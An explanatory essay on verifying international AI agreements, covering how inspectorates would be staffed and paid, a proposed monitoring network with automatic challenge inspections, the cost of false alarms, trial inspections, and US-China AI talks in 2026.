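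Stationing inspectors permanently takes far more people. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. One post at each of 400 sites would therefore need 2,000 people, while covering only the 20 largest sites would need 100.

Recruiting qualified inspectors may be harder than funding their salaries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI companies would readily hire good AI inspectors, whereas nuclear inspectors have few private employers to choose from.

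Paying all 320 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $160 million a year, less than the hardware at a single 10,000-chip site. They don't all need to be senior engineers, since people with other training can count chips, check seals and examine cables. If 50 earned $500,000 and the other 270 earned $130,000, salaries would come to about $60 million.

An international body might still struggle to pay some of its staff four times as much as their colleagues. Without higher pay, an engineer who gave up a $500,000 job to spend five years inspecting for $130,000 would lose $1.85 million. Some people would take the job anyway because they think the work matters. Others might inspect for a few years and then return to industry, which would give them a reason not to annoy a future employer. Barring inspectors from industry jobs for a year or two after they leave would reduce this conflict of interest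 but make recruiting harder.

The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this rule for driving away expertise. At an agency with 320 inspectors, the same limit would force out about 46 a year on average. But they also note that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons have hardly changed since the 1990s. An engineer who left industry seven years ago might know little about current training methods unless the agency kept retraining her. Short exchanges with national AI institutes could help, although the host may suspect staff on loan from a rival government of spying.

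### An inspectorate that doesn't wait for an accusation

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI inspectorate, separate from the IAEA. It would involve industry much as the OPCW does, but its monitoring would work more like the global network of 337 facilities that detects nuclear tests.

The proposal has three layers. The first and main layer is a global monitoring network that collects power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that operators volunteer. In the second, inspectors would visit sites when the network detected something odd or a member state requested it, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. The third is a right to challenge a suspicious site, which takes effect automatically when the data show an anomaly in compute use.

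The automatic trigger is the most original part, because it doesn't rely on governments to request challenge inspections, which they are reluctant to do. If a site's power use passes an agreed limit without explanation, inspectors could go there without any government having to accuse another.

How well this works depends on the error rate. Suppose the network checks 400 sites every week and wrongly flags 1% of them, producing about 208 false alarms a year. If there were also two real violations and the network caught both, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Inspecting after all 210 alarms would keep the inspectors busy, but it would help politically, because visits would be so routine that they implied nothing about the host's guilt.

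Governments would argue instead about the threshold that triggers a visit, because whoever sets it decides how many visits each country gets. The data is a bigger weakness, because a government that is cheating on an AI agreement could alter its electricity records and wouldn't volunteer accurate readings. A country that tests a nuclear bomb, by contrast, can't stop the shock waves from reaching sensors abroad. Chip export records are harder for one country to falsify because the seller keeps a copy.

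Belfield suggests a more gradual route to an International AI Agency. National AI institutes would first test models together, then agree on safeguards, and only later monitor compliance and try out data center audits and inspections. Countries would have a reason to join because those without an approved system of regulation couldn't import advanced chips. This incentive is strong today, when few companies can make such chips, but it would weaken as China and others learned to make their own.

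### Trial inspections or reliable verification first?

Secure chips and shared data centers could be years away, so inspectors could start with small visits and improve them over time, as nuclear inspectors did. Baker expects early visits to set a precedent and to show companies, while the stakes are low, whether inspections disrupt their work or expose their secrets.

Other fields have used rehearsals this way. Britain practiced challenge inspections at its own military sites before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, and the experience helped shape managed access. The organization preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban held a large practice inspection in Jordan in 2014, although the treaty has never entered into force.

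The argument for waiting is that a weak system can be worse than none if countries rely on it. Suppose a government gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, and they catch it with probability *p*. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If *p* is 0.41, as calculated in the invented example of the official's visit to country B, the loss has to be at least 1.44 times the gain. A government that thought a secret AI model would give it a decisive military lead might not expect any penalty that large. Baker adds that weak monitoring tempts honest countries to cheat because they fear that others will do so first. An early inspection could also expose weights or code before anyone had built the equipment to protect them.

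Both arguments are sound, but they concern different decisions. Inspectors can practice at a willing company's site long before any country relies on inspections for its security. A developer that has already published a model's weights would be a good first host because inspectors couldn't steal weights that are already public, though its data and training code might still be secret. Governments shouldn't agree to a limit that makes them vulnerable to cheating until such trials have shown how often inspectors miss it.

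### The United States and China

Most proposals for inspecting AI abroad would achieve little unless the United States and China took part. Their presidents have agreed to discuss AI's risks, but the published terms don't let either country inspect the other.

During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, they set up a formal dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information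 the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Before the next meeting, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing advice is much less intrusive than letting the other side check that the tests took place.

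Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected to that rule, but Xi still called for closer cooperation against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

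This promise would be extremely difficult to inspect. One software setting may determine whether a weapon needs a person's approval to attack, and the operator could change it after the inspectors left. To check the setting, inspectors would need to see some of a country's most secret systems. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, *c* is very high and *s* is close to zero.

On November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or how the two countries would apply them. The guardrails could in principle include inspection. But Trump had said at the summit that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, and he might well consider an international inspectorate an example of it.

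The incident channel requires less of both countries, and the victim of an incident can sometimes check the other side's account against its own computer logs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Even this channel might not last, in his view, unless they found a way to protect sensitive information.

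Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He points out that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi still have tariffs to settle and are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
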